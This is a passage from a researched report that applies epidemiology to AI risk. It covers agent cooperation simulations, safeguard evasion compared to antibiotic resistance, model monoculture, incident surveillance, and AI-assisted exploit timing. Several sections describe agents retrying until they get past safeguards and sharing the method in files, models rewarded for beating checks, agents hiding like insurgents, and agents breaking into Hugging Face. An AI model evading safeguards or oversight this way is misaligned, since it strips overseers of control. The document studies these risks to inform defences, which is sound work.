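| Starting rule | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Units of beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
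| Share, and refuse farms that don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Strict enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Strict enforcers gave humans a larger share than farms that only refused selfish partners. But they turned down so many trades that production fell, so humans got about the same amount of beer either way. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about 25% more beer than strict ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

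Sharing declined under every rule. By rounds 80 to 100, humans got only about 6% of the beer under the first three rules. Pragmatic farms gave a larger share throughout, but it also kept falling. Most farms weakened their promises to humans, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, without becoming openly selfish. Each farm could keep no more than ten principles, so part of the decline came from poor record-keeping rather than competition. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it, so his formula was too optimistic in treating both as equally likely.

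The pragmatic rule also did best in ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and in single runs with GPT-5 mini. The ranking of the other rules is less certain. In one of the GPT-5 mini runs, strict enforcers gave humans less than did farms that only refused selfish partners.

A stylised game like this can show that a population of well-behaved agents may not stay well behaved, and it can expose a weakness in a rule that sounds tough. It can't show how fast real agents would change. Chassang chose the high death and rewriting rates so that the simulations would need less computation, so 100 rounds do not correspond to any particular number of months or years. He also removed all human control, whereas a real company could notice that sharing was falling and restore every agent's original constitution.

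Enforcement also depends on agents knowing each other's real principles and needing each other, and these conditions may not hold. A published constitution does not prove that an agent follows it. And if one company grew both crops and brewed the beer, other farms would gain nothing by refusing to trade with it.

Cooperation among agents also depends on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Those 2024 models are out of date, but the experiment suggests that a rule that works with one model may fail with another.

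### Lessons from antibiotic resistance

Bacteria can pass resistance to each other, sometimes even across species, through small rings of DNA called plasmids. Chassang compares this with agents that exchange useful methods through text, code and files, and he takes several lessons from medicine. But a company designs its AI systems and can change every copy on its servers, whereas nobody designed bacteria or can update them. This difference may invalidate the comparison for some lessons but not others.

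Weak defences can make the AI systems that survive them harder to control, just as a dose of antibiotic too low to stop ordinary bacteria still favours resistant ones. Chassang argues that an agent can learn to get around a weak safeguard if it meets that safeguard repeatedly and nobody contains the agent. Laboratories that run experiments with poor security therefore create a danger for everyone else.

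Containment matters because it limits the number of attempts. If a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts, an agent that can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the operator shuts it down after three failures, the chance is 3%. But if 33 agents get three attempts each, the chance that one of them succeeds is again 63%, and all the others can then learn the method from a note in a shared file. Chassang therefore wants operators to stop a misbehaving agent and also to trace and lock away the files it has created or used.

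Central control addresses part of this problem. Goemans and colleagues note that current language models are largely static, because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. An agent that finds a way past a safeguard usually retains the method only by writing it down, so a company can clear the agent's memory and repair the safeguard. Central control fails for open-weight models, which their developers cannot update once other people are running copies. It also fails during training, when a model rewarded for getting past a weak check gets better at doing so, because the developer's own design process is then producing the resistance.

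Stress tests also need oversight. Medical researchers sometimes expose microbes to increasing doses of a drug to learn how resistance is likely to develop, and biosafety rules govern this work because it can create dangerous strains. Chassang proposes similar controls for AI experiments designed to extend capabilities or defeat safeguards, which would tighten as the capabilities become more dangerous. Researchers might have to register the riskiest experiments with an independent body, keep logs and report incidents. Reviewers would consider how a model could change during the experiment as well as what it could do at the start.

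AI developers can run a test on an isolated copy, delete the copy and send a repair to all their users. This makes stress tests more useful than they are in medicine, where a new drug takes years, so rules that block testing would do more harm. Oversight is still necessary because developers can't predict from a system's design everything it will learn. Hammond and colleagues cite agents that learned to use tools and coordinate while playing a simple game of hide and seek. The tests that Crawley and Tanaka recommend also carry a risk. If the threshold is 463 agents, a test with 500 could start the growth it is meant to detect, so the containment has to work before the test begins.

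The World Health Organization recommends reserving certain antibiotics for cases where other treatments are inadequate, so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. Chassang suggests keeping some of the most capable AI models out of general use and having them monitor and control other agents, which would have had no chance to adapt to them.

The objection is strongest here, because a company can retrain or replace a monitoring model much faster than researchers can develop an antibiotic. Unlike a reserved drug, a reserved model also loses its advantage when other developers catch up, even if no agent has ever encountered it. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so governments would have to keep renewing the reserve. Meanwhile, hospitals and utilities would go without some of the best tools for finding their own weaknesses. A small reserve for monitoring, with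 early access for defenders like these, seems easier to justify than holding back every leading model.

Bacteria also can't plan, and Chassang admits this limits the comparison. He suggests agents that plan and hide may resemble insurgents, who depend on the people around them to keep quiet. Developers could train ordinary agents to recognise misconduct in others, preserve the evidence and report it to humans. This would help only if enough agents could recognise the misconduct, which is less likely if they all run on the same model.

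### Monoculture and errors that coincide

The term monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models.

The formal argument against monoculture comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan, who in 2021 studied decision-makers that score people with the same method. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared method can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. This happens because decision-makers who share a method make the same mistakes, while independent mistakes partly cancel out.

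Suppose, for example, that staff at each of ten banks wrongly reject 15% of good loan applicants, independently of the other banks. A shared AI model would wrongly reject only 10%, so every bank has a reason to adopt it. But if all ten adopt it, the same 10% of good applicants cannot get a loan from any of them. With independent staff, a good applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten banks is about six in a billion.

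Monoculture doesn't harm everyone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes work by Peng and Garg on markets that match applicants with places. They found that a shared method can help applicants identify realistic options but makes results much more variable for high-risk individuals.

Researchers have started to measure how much AI systems' errors overlap. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents using the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The agents' market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error on the market's score was about five percentage points, so the market may not have been less accurate than a single agent, but there was no sign that the other nine agents helped.

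The figure of 1.4 follows from the correlation between the agents' errors, r, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. A group of n forecasters is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r, which is about 1.5 for the average correlation of 0.68. Even a million copies of the same model would be worth fewer than two independent forecasters. A company that asks ten copies to check a decision gets much less protection than it would from ten independent checkers.

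Models bought from different companies may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to some questions during training.

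These correlations probably exaggerate how many flaws the models share, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors on this measure. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and doesn't happen, everyone who correctly predicted 70% is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A group of good human forecasters answering the same questions would provide a fairer comparison.

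*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a broader objection. To say that models agree too much, researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect, and this depends on what they take into account. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model is then right 60% of the time. Researchers who ignore difficulty would expect the models to both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions. The real figure would be 70% if the models had nothing in common beyond finding the same questions hard. Researchers often can't correct for this properly, because they identify hard questions by looking at which ones models get wrong.

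If every hospital's AI system fails on the same unusual case, patients suffer whether the systems share a flaw or the case is difficult. The cause may therefore not matter at first to someone preparing for an emergency. It becomes important when choosing a remedy, because a second supplier can protect against a flaw in one company's model but not against a case that every available model gets wrong.

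### What diversity costs

Diversity need not make each model less accurate, since equally accurate models can make different mistakes. But *Monoculture Robust Learning* warns that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it. The extra training and testing costs money, and the benefit goes mostly to society as a whole rather than to whoever pays. A hospital, for example, has little reason to choose a product that is worse for its own use just to make it less likely that many hospitals fail at the same time.

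The trade-off is easiest to see with two products. Suppose product A has a 5% chance per year of a failure that disables every hospital using it, product B has an 8% chance, and the two fail independently.

| | All 100 hospitals use A | 50 use A and 50 use B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals disabled per year | 5 | 6.5 |
| Chance that at least 50 are disabled | 5% | 12.6% |
| Chance that all 100 are disabled | 5% | 0.4% |

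Diversity makes failures more common and increases the average damage, but makes a complete collapse about 12 times less likely. This trade-off is worthwhile if the hospitals that are still working can take in patients from the others, but not if an attacker who breaks into any hospital can reach all the rest, because a second product gives the attacker another way in. The benefit also depends on the products not sharing components that can disable both. If half of A's failures came from a component that B also used, and so disabled B as well, the chance of a complete collapse would rise from 0.4% to more than 2.5%.

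Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing model updates gradually, which both offer some protection without a second model. If a company updates a tenth of its customers each day and notices a fault on the first day, it can stop the update before it reaches the other 90%. But a security repair released on the same schedule takes ten days to reach everyone, which lengthens the patch gap that attackers can exploit. Companies can usually release changes to an agent's behaviour in stages, but urgent security repairs should reach everyone as quickly as basic testing allows.

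## Setting up surveillance of AI use and of harm

Epidemic and ecological models lack reliable figures for how often AI systems cause harm and how many people those systems reach. Public health agencies get comparable figures through surveillance, which means continuously collecting and analyzing data on harm and exposure in order to act on it. To do the same for AI, an agency would define what counts as a case, find sources that record cases, estimate how many people are exposed and correct for unreported cases. It would then set the number of cases that triggers an alert and name the people who must respond.

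### Defining a case

"AI-enabled fraud" is too vague a category to count. One analyst might include every deceptive message that a model helped to write, and another only the messages that led to a theft. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed form of question that makes the analyst state who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For phishing, the question might be how many of the hospital employees who receive outside email give away a password each year. This question leaves out failed attempts, so someone studying how often staff resist such messages would need a different one.

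Laws also contain case definitions, and a narrow one can exclude the events that give the earliest warning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, these include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The National Law Review also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

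California's first AI safety law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A break-in that injures nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that kills, so a definition of reportable incidents that requires injury excludes some of the best evidence. A wider definition brings in more trivial reports to review.

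### Where reports come from

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which volunteers contribute to, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Mengesha and colleagues warn that both over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, widespread harm. They are therefore weakest at recording small harms that accumulate without any single event making the news.

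Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gap, but the existing duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that develop or use "high-risk" systems must report to national authorities instead, and nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. So for now, the EU's reporting duties apply mainly to general-purpose models.

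California already requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Developers who fail to comply can be penalised up to $1 million per violation. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential portal that also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It will publish anonymised yearly totals from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which has a similarly narrow scope, takes effect the same year.

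None of these laws would give a government a count of the people who lose money to AI-written messages. For that kind of misuse, the developers' own reports are often more useful. A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine suspicious accounts, ban them and describe what they were doing. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that used its Claude models. But each company chooses what to look for and what to publish, and a rise in bans may only mean that its detection has improved. Ban figures would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many accounts they examined and how their detection methods had changed.

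AI agents create another gap, because a website usually can't tell who is responsible for an agent that visits it. An agent identifier is a proposed label that an agent would show when it acts. It would name the agent's operator or give a code that an authority could look up, and a cryptographic signature would make it hard to forge. If 500 agents tried stolen passwords at ten banks, the banks could see from the labels that all 500 had the same operator and ask that operator to stop them. Identifiers would be most useful for accidents involving law-abiding companies, since a criminal can remove the label or steal someone else's. Websites could restrict agents without labels, but they would first have to distinguish those agents from human visitors, and people might then have to prove their identity to browse.

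Most of these sources miss models run on private hardware, so misuse can appear to fall when it is rising. Suppose cases of misuse double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the share on monitored services drops from 80% to 30%. Even if developers detect every case on their services, their total falls from 800 to 600. Stricter monitoring can create the same false impression by driving users away. Developers' reports are therefore most informative during the adaptation buffer, before an open-weight model offers the same capability.

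### Why counts mislead

A count of reports combines the number of harmful events with the chance that somebody reports each one. The number of events in turn depends on how many people use the system. If a share q of events leads to a report, then

events per user = reports / (q × users).

Suppose that in one year the number of users triples, people become twice as likely to report incidents, and reports rise from 100 to 200. A newspaper could truthfully write that reported incidents had doubled.

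| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Share of events reported | 10% | 20% |
| Actual events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Events per million users | 10 | 3.3 |

The number of events has not changed, and the risk per user has fallen by two-thirds. This conclusion depends on the reporting rate, which is usually the least certain figure. If the second year's reporting rate were 5%, there would have been 4,000 events, or 13 per million users, and the risk would have risen. At a reporting rate of about 6.7%, the risk would have stayed the same.

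Epidemiologists can estimate a reporting rate by comparing two lists. Suppose one database holds 100 incidents, another holds 80, and eight appear in both. The first database contains eight of the second's 80, or 10%, so its 100 incidents suggest a true total of about 1,000. The method assumes that appearing in one list makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Two databases built from the same newspapers break this assumption. If their shared sources raised the overlap from eight to 20, the estimate would wrongly fall from 1,000 to 400.

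Recent months also look safer than they were because reports arrive late. The delay averaged 170 days for the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied. Analysts correct for this by "nowcasting", which uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If 40% of incidents are normally reported within a month, and 20 have been reported after one month, the likely total is 50. The correction fails if reporting suddenly speeds up, for example after a scandal.

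Mengesha and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate how many American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm each year received a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that the actual number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful reply fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a 59% probability that the rate had fallen while exposure grew, a 10% probability that both had risen, and a 32% probability to no clear result.

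This estimate relies heavily on one company's data. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by the share of bad replies that OpenAI had reported for its own models. The falling rate therefore reflects OpenAI's reported improvement on deliberately difficult conversations, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbot. For some purposes, the total matters as much as the rate. A regulator judging safeguards needs to know that a smaller share of conversations went badly, but a crisis helpline has to plan for 1.6 million more bad conversations.

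Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

### Who is exposed

The number of users is often the wrong denominator for calculating rates of harm from AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, and ambient exposure, which comes from the surroundings, such as a hospital using an algorithm to decide who waits longest. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still have an insurance claim rejected by a machine or receive a fraudulent call from a cloned voice. The denominator for voice fraud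 is therefore everyone with a telephone.

Parikh and colleagues liken studying AI's effects through company logs to studying smoking by looking only at people who buy cigarettes. Surveys also reach people who do not use AI. In one survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, give or take about three percentage points. A survey of that size can measure exposure well, but it would almost certainly miss a form of misuse that involves one person in a million. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to people's health, so researchers can describe who uses AI but not whether it helps or harms them.

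*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes starting surveillance inside institutions such as hospitals and banks. Each time a professional consulted an AI system, software would record the task, the AI's conclusion and its reasons. A second model would assess how serious a mistake could be and whether the answer followed the rules and had supporting evidence. The software would also record whether the professional rejected the answer and what they chose instead. Because the records would include ordinary uses as well as failures, the institution could calculate a failure rate.

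In a small demonstration, the second model scored 57 treatment plans, one each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists for each of 19 fictional patients with rheumatic disease. When the model scored the same plans again, it gave the same rating for following policy 84% of the time and for evidence 81% of the time, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate. It rated GPT-4's evidence slightly above the specialists', partly because it gave no credit for evidence outside the guideline it was given. Tempest-Walters recognises this problem and leaves the crucial test, whether low scores predict harm to patients, to future research.

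The two proposals complement each other, since a survey can find people whom an institution's records leave out, and the records can show which kinds of advice go wrong. Neither would do much to measure crime. Tempest-Walters' method requires an accountable professional and a set of rules to compare the answer with, which a fraudster doesn't have. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends combining monitoring of individual systems with longer-term data on where AI is used and what incidents follow, which would at least show where the records disagree.

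### What voluntary databases can recover

Abraham and colleagues tested whether incident databases can show how a risk is developing, even if they cannot give its exact size. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
- endemic but mitigated
- rare and mitigated

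A harm can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy, so a rare harm might need only occasional checks, while a fast-growing one needs investigators immediately.

Self-driving cars allowed an unusually good test because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers assigned a phase to each month twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the official collision records. The two sets of phases matched in 15% of 85 months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The database also missed three of the five turning points in the official record.

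Part of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database contained no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, whereas the official records contained at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, which is better but still far too unreliable to base policy on. The official data were also needed to see that mileage was growing. Collisions and other incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to decline, although the decline was not statistically significant.

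The researchers then read the incident reports without using the official data. They identified the arrival of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in risk. The researchers conclude that experts can find patterns that the statistics miss. This is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history, so hindsight may have helped them. An independent panel would have to repeat the exercise to find out whether it did.

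Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, have no official record to check against. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They adjusted for exposure using the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and for media attention using Google searches. Their adjusted measure of risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump remained when they changed the statistical settings.

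The date is therefore stable, but the measure could still be wrong. GitHub popularity reflects what interests programmers, and it misses people who use commercial apps. The researchers link the jump to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to date from 2023, so they can't explain a change in 2022. The researchers also used judgement in choosing the phase. Under the full set of rules, deepfakes since 2022 would count as endemic but mitigated. The researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

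The car study suggests that a voluntary database is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not for learning whether they are becoming more common. In the deepfake study, the database produced a clear signal that nobody could verify. Such signals can still be widely reported. Four days after an AI Incident Database blog post described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model", a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

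### Watching for harm whatever caused it

The victim of a phishing message rarely knows whether AI wrote it, and a doctor cannot tell from a patient's symptoms whether AI helped someone design the virus. An agency can instead count all the harm, whether or not AI was involved. Banks can report stolen transfers, hospitals can report hours without working computers, and security researchers can set up decoy machines and record who attacks them. These sources also cover damage done with private models. They don't show how much of the damage is due to AI, which matters when deciding whether to restrict a model but much less when deciding whether to send help.

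Disease surveillance through sewage is the most developed version of this idea. Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses, often before they see a doctor, and one sample can cover a whole city. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many cities tested sewage for the virus, but those tests looked for a known genetic sequence and would miss an unfamiliar pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software can search those fragments for relatives of known pathogens, signs of genetic engineering, or any sequence that becomes steadily more common.

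A virus is hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mostly bacteria. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people catch a virus in a given week, one sequencing read in 10 million comes from that virus, and that analysts need ten such reads to raise an alarm. With a billion reads a week, they would expect to raise it once 0.1% of people were catching the virus each week, or 1,000 people in a city of a million. An outbreak that started with ten infections a week and doubled weekly would reach this level after 6.6 weeks.

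The next table assumes that sequencing costs $1,000 per billion reads, and leaves out staff and sampling. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Reads per week | Sequencing cost per year | New infections per week when detectable | Time to alarm if results take two weeks | Time to alarm if results take one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $52,000 | 1,000 | 8.6 weeks | 7.6 weeks |
| 10 billion | $520,000 | 100 | 5.3 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

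Ten times as much sequencing brings the alarm forward by 3.3 weeks. Getting results a week sooner gains as much time as doubling the sequencing, because the outbreak doubles every week. So a city with slow couriers or an overworked laboratory should probably fix those problems before buying more sequencing.

The result also depends on the virus. If infected people shed a hundredth as much of its genetic material into sewage, a billion reads a week would not detect it until 100,000 people were catching it each week. Hospitals would probably notice first. Even with the original virus, if one infected person in 50 needed hospital treatment, 1,000 infections would produce 20 patients with the same unfamiliar illness, and an alert doctor might raise the alarm. Sewage surveillance gains the most time for infections that spread widely before causing serious symptoms. It misses people without sewers,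 and it cannot identify who released a pathogen.

### When to raise an alarm, and who must answer

Raising an alert threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed outbreaks. Suppose each hospital region normally averages ten computer break-ins a week, with only random variation.

| Alert when weekly cases reach | False alarms in one region | False alarms across 100 regions | Chance of catching a doubling in its first week |
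|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 a year | About 250 a year | 84% |
| 20 | One every 5 to 6 years | About 18 a year | 53% |

The lower threshold may suit one region, but a national office would get about five false alarms a week. Real AI incident counts also vary much more than this model assumes. In the data Abraham and colleagues used, the variance (a measure of how widely counts are scattered) was 12 to 14 times the average, while the model assumes the two are equal. With that much scatter, a quiet region would often reach 20 cases by chance, so an agency has to set thresholds from its own records.

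Warning systems can perform badly in practice. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes an independent test of a widely used sepsis warning model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays, but only 12% of those alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Staff who receive about seven false alarms for each real one may start to ignore all alerts.

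Someone also needs both the duty and the power to respond. If break-ins to hospital computer systems increased, a national cybersecurity agency might have a day to confirm the increase, warn other hospitals and send technicians. California splits these roles between the Office of Emergency Services, which reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties. Abraham and colleagues recommend reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

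Their two cases differ most in what happened after the warning. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once and several states investigated. No one could recall deepfake software that thousands of people had already copied, but platforms could still act. The researchers found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, while later international declarations had no clear benefit. Many things changed in those years, so the policy may not have caused the fall, but the finding suggests that an alert about a diffuse risk should go first to whoever controls a channel the harm passes through, such as a platform or a bank.

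### Privacy and abuse of power

These forms of surveillance reveal very different amounts about individuals. A sewage sample from a million people identifies almost nobody, but one from a single prison or student residence could reveal that a small group has a particular infection or uses a particular drug. Sequencing also picks up human DNA. A government can reduce these privacy risks by sampling only large areas, deleting human sequences and publishing what its laboratories search for.

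Chatbot records are far more revealing, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A system that searches these records for questions about dangerous viruses could search for questions about a protest if it were given a new list of terms. Agent identifiers are similarly dangerous if a government can use them to reconstruct what a person's assistant has read and bought. If such monitoring went far enough, it would become the constant recording that Bostrom imagined for preventive policing.

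Monitoring can also make its own data less useful, because users who expect the state to read their conversations have a reason to move to private models, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason. The state would then lose much of the warning that monitoring was meant to provide, but would still hold records on everyone who stayed.

Agencies can often get the figures they need without identifying anyone. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 companies whether they have concealed a break-in. Each company secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. About 500 companies will say yes because of the coin. If 550 say yes in total, the extra 50 come from the roughly 500 that answered truthfully, so about 10% of companies have concealed a break-in. The regulator can't tell from a company's "yes" whether that company concealed one. The margin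 of error is about six percentage points, compared with two if every company answered truthfully, and the regulator would need to ask about 11 times as many companies to get the same precision.

Surveys and pooled data can measure trends, but stopping a particular attack requires knowing who is behind it. A reasonable compromise is to use these methods for routine surveillance and require a court order before anyone opens an individual's records. An independent body could hold the data, delete them after a fixed period and publish how often the police asked for them. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data with independent researchers under privacy protections, because the companies now control the evidence about their own products.

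Whether early warning justifies the loss of privacy depends on the source of the data. Sewage sequencing might give a city weeks of extra time to respond to a pandemic while revealing very little private information, so it is easy to justify if the laboratories are fast enough. Routine searches of everyone's chatbot conversations are much harder to justify. They may catch careless offenders while only hosted models have a dangerous capability, but they will catch fewer as open-weight models gain that capability, and the government will keep the same power to read people's conversations.

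## Making society harder to harm

Most protection has to be in place before a warning arrives. A warning that attacks are rising does little to help a hospital with outdated software or a country with no masks in storage. Protection is most developed in cybersecurity and biology, where defenders already know many of the steps an attacker must take. Other measures, such as safer default settings and insurance, reduce many kinds of harm across a whole population.

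### From a flaw's discovery to its repair

Several people must act before users are safe from a software flaw. Somebody finds the flaw, confirms it is real and reports it to the people who maintain the program's code. The maintainers write a repair, test it and publish it. Every organisation that uses the program must then install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair becomes available if that happens sooner.

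An attacker can find a software flaw before the defenders do, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. Working backwards used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, timed how quickly Anthropic's models could build such exploits. Mythos Preview built the first of its eight Firefox exploits in just under an hour, and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had typically taken 19 days to ship the repairs for those flaws to users. Companies that use Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows usually wait seven days for a repair to reach 90% of their machines, and the service forces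 a restart only on day 11.

These were laboratory exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine rather than the whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which all take time.

Organisations were already taking longer to install software patches before Mythos Preview appeared. The 2026 edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use. Tenable supplied some of the data and sells products for managing such flaws, but Verizon's own researchers also blamed slow patching more than AI for the rise in break-ins, according to CPO Magazine's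 *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

Suppose an organisation takes 43 days to install a repair and attackers take 30 days to build an exploit from it. The organisation is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days. To get back to 13 days, the organisation would have to install repairs within 14 days.

Installing software fixes faster does not help against an attacker who finds the flaw first. In 2018, attackers began using a flaw an average of 63 days after its fix came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025, they began an estimated average of seven days before the fix came out. These averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. To counter early attacks, defenders have to find the flaw first or limit what an intruder can do, for example by keeping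 backups on a separate system.

AI has saved defenders the most time in finding flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Models can also write fixes and check new code before release. They speed up installation much less, because an electricity company, for example, still has to test a fix on its own equipment and find a time when it can safely restart the machines.

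### What early access achieved

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Its first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Repairing a widely used program protects everyone who installs the new version, so a few partners can protect billions of people.

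In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had included few organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than the 200 partners.

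Partners mostly repair their own code, while open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, depends on outside maintainers who are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of what happened to the findings. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026) and were current on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
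| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers had repaired 12% of all reported findings, meaning that a corrected version exists, though Anthropic notes that many users may not have installed it.

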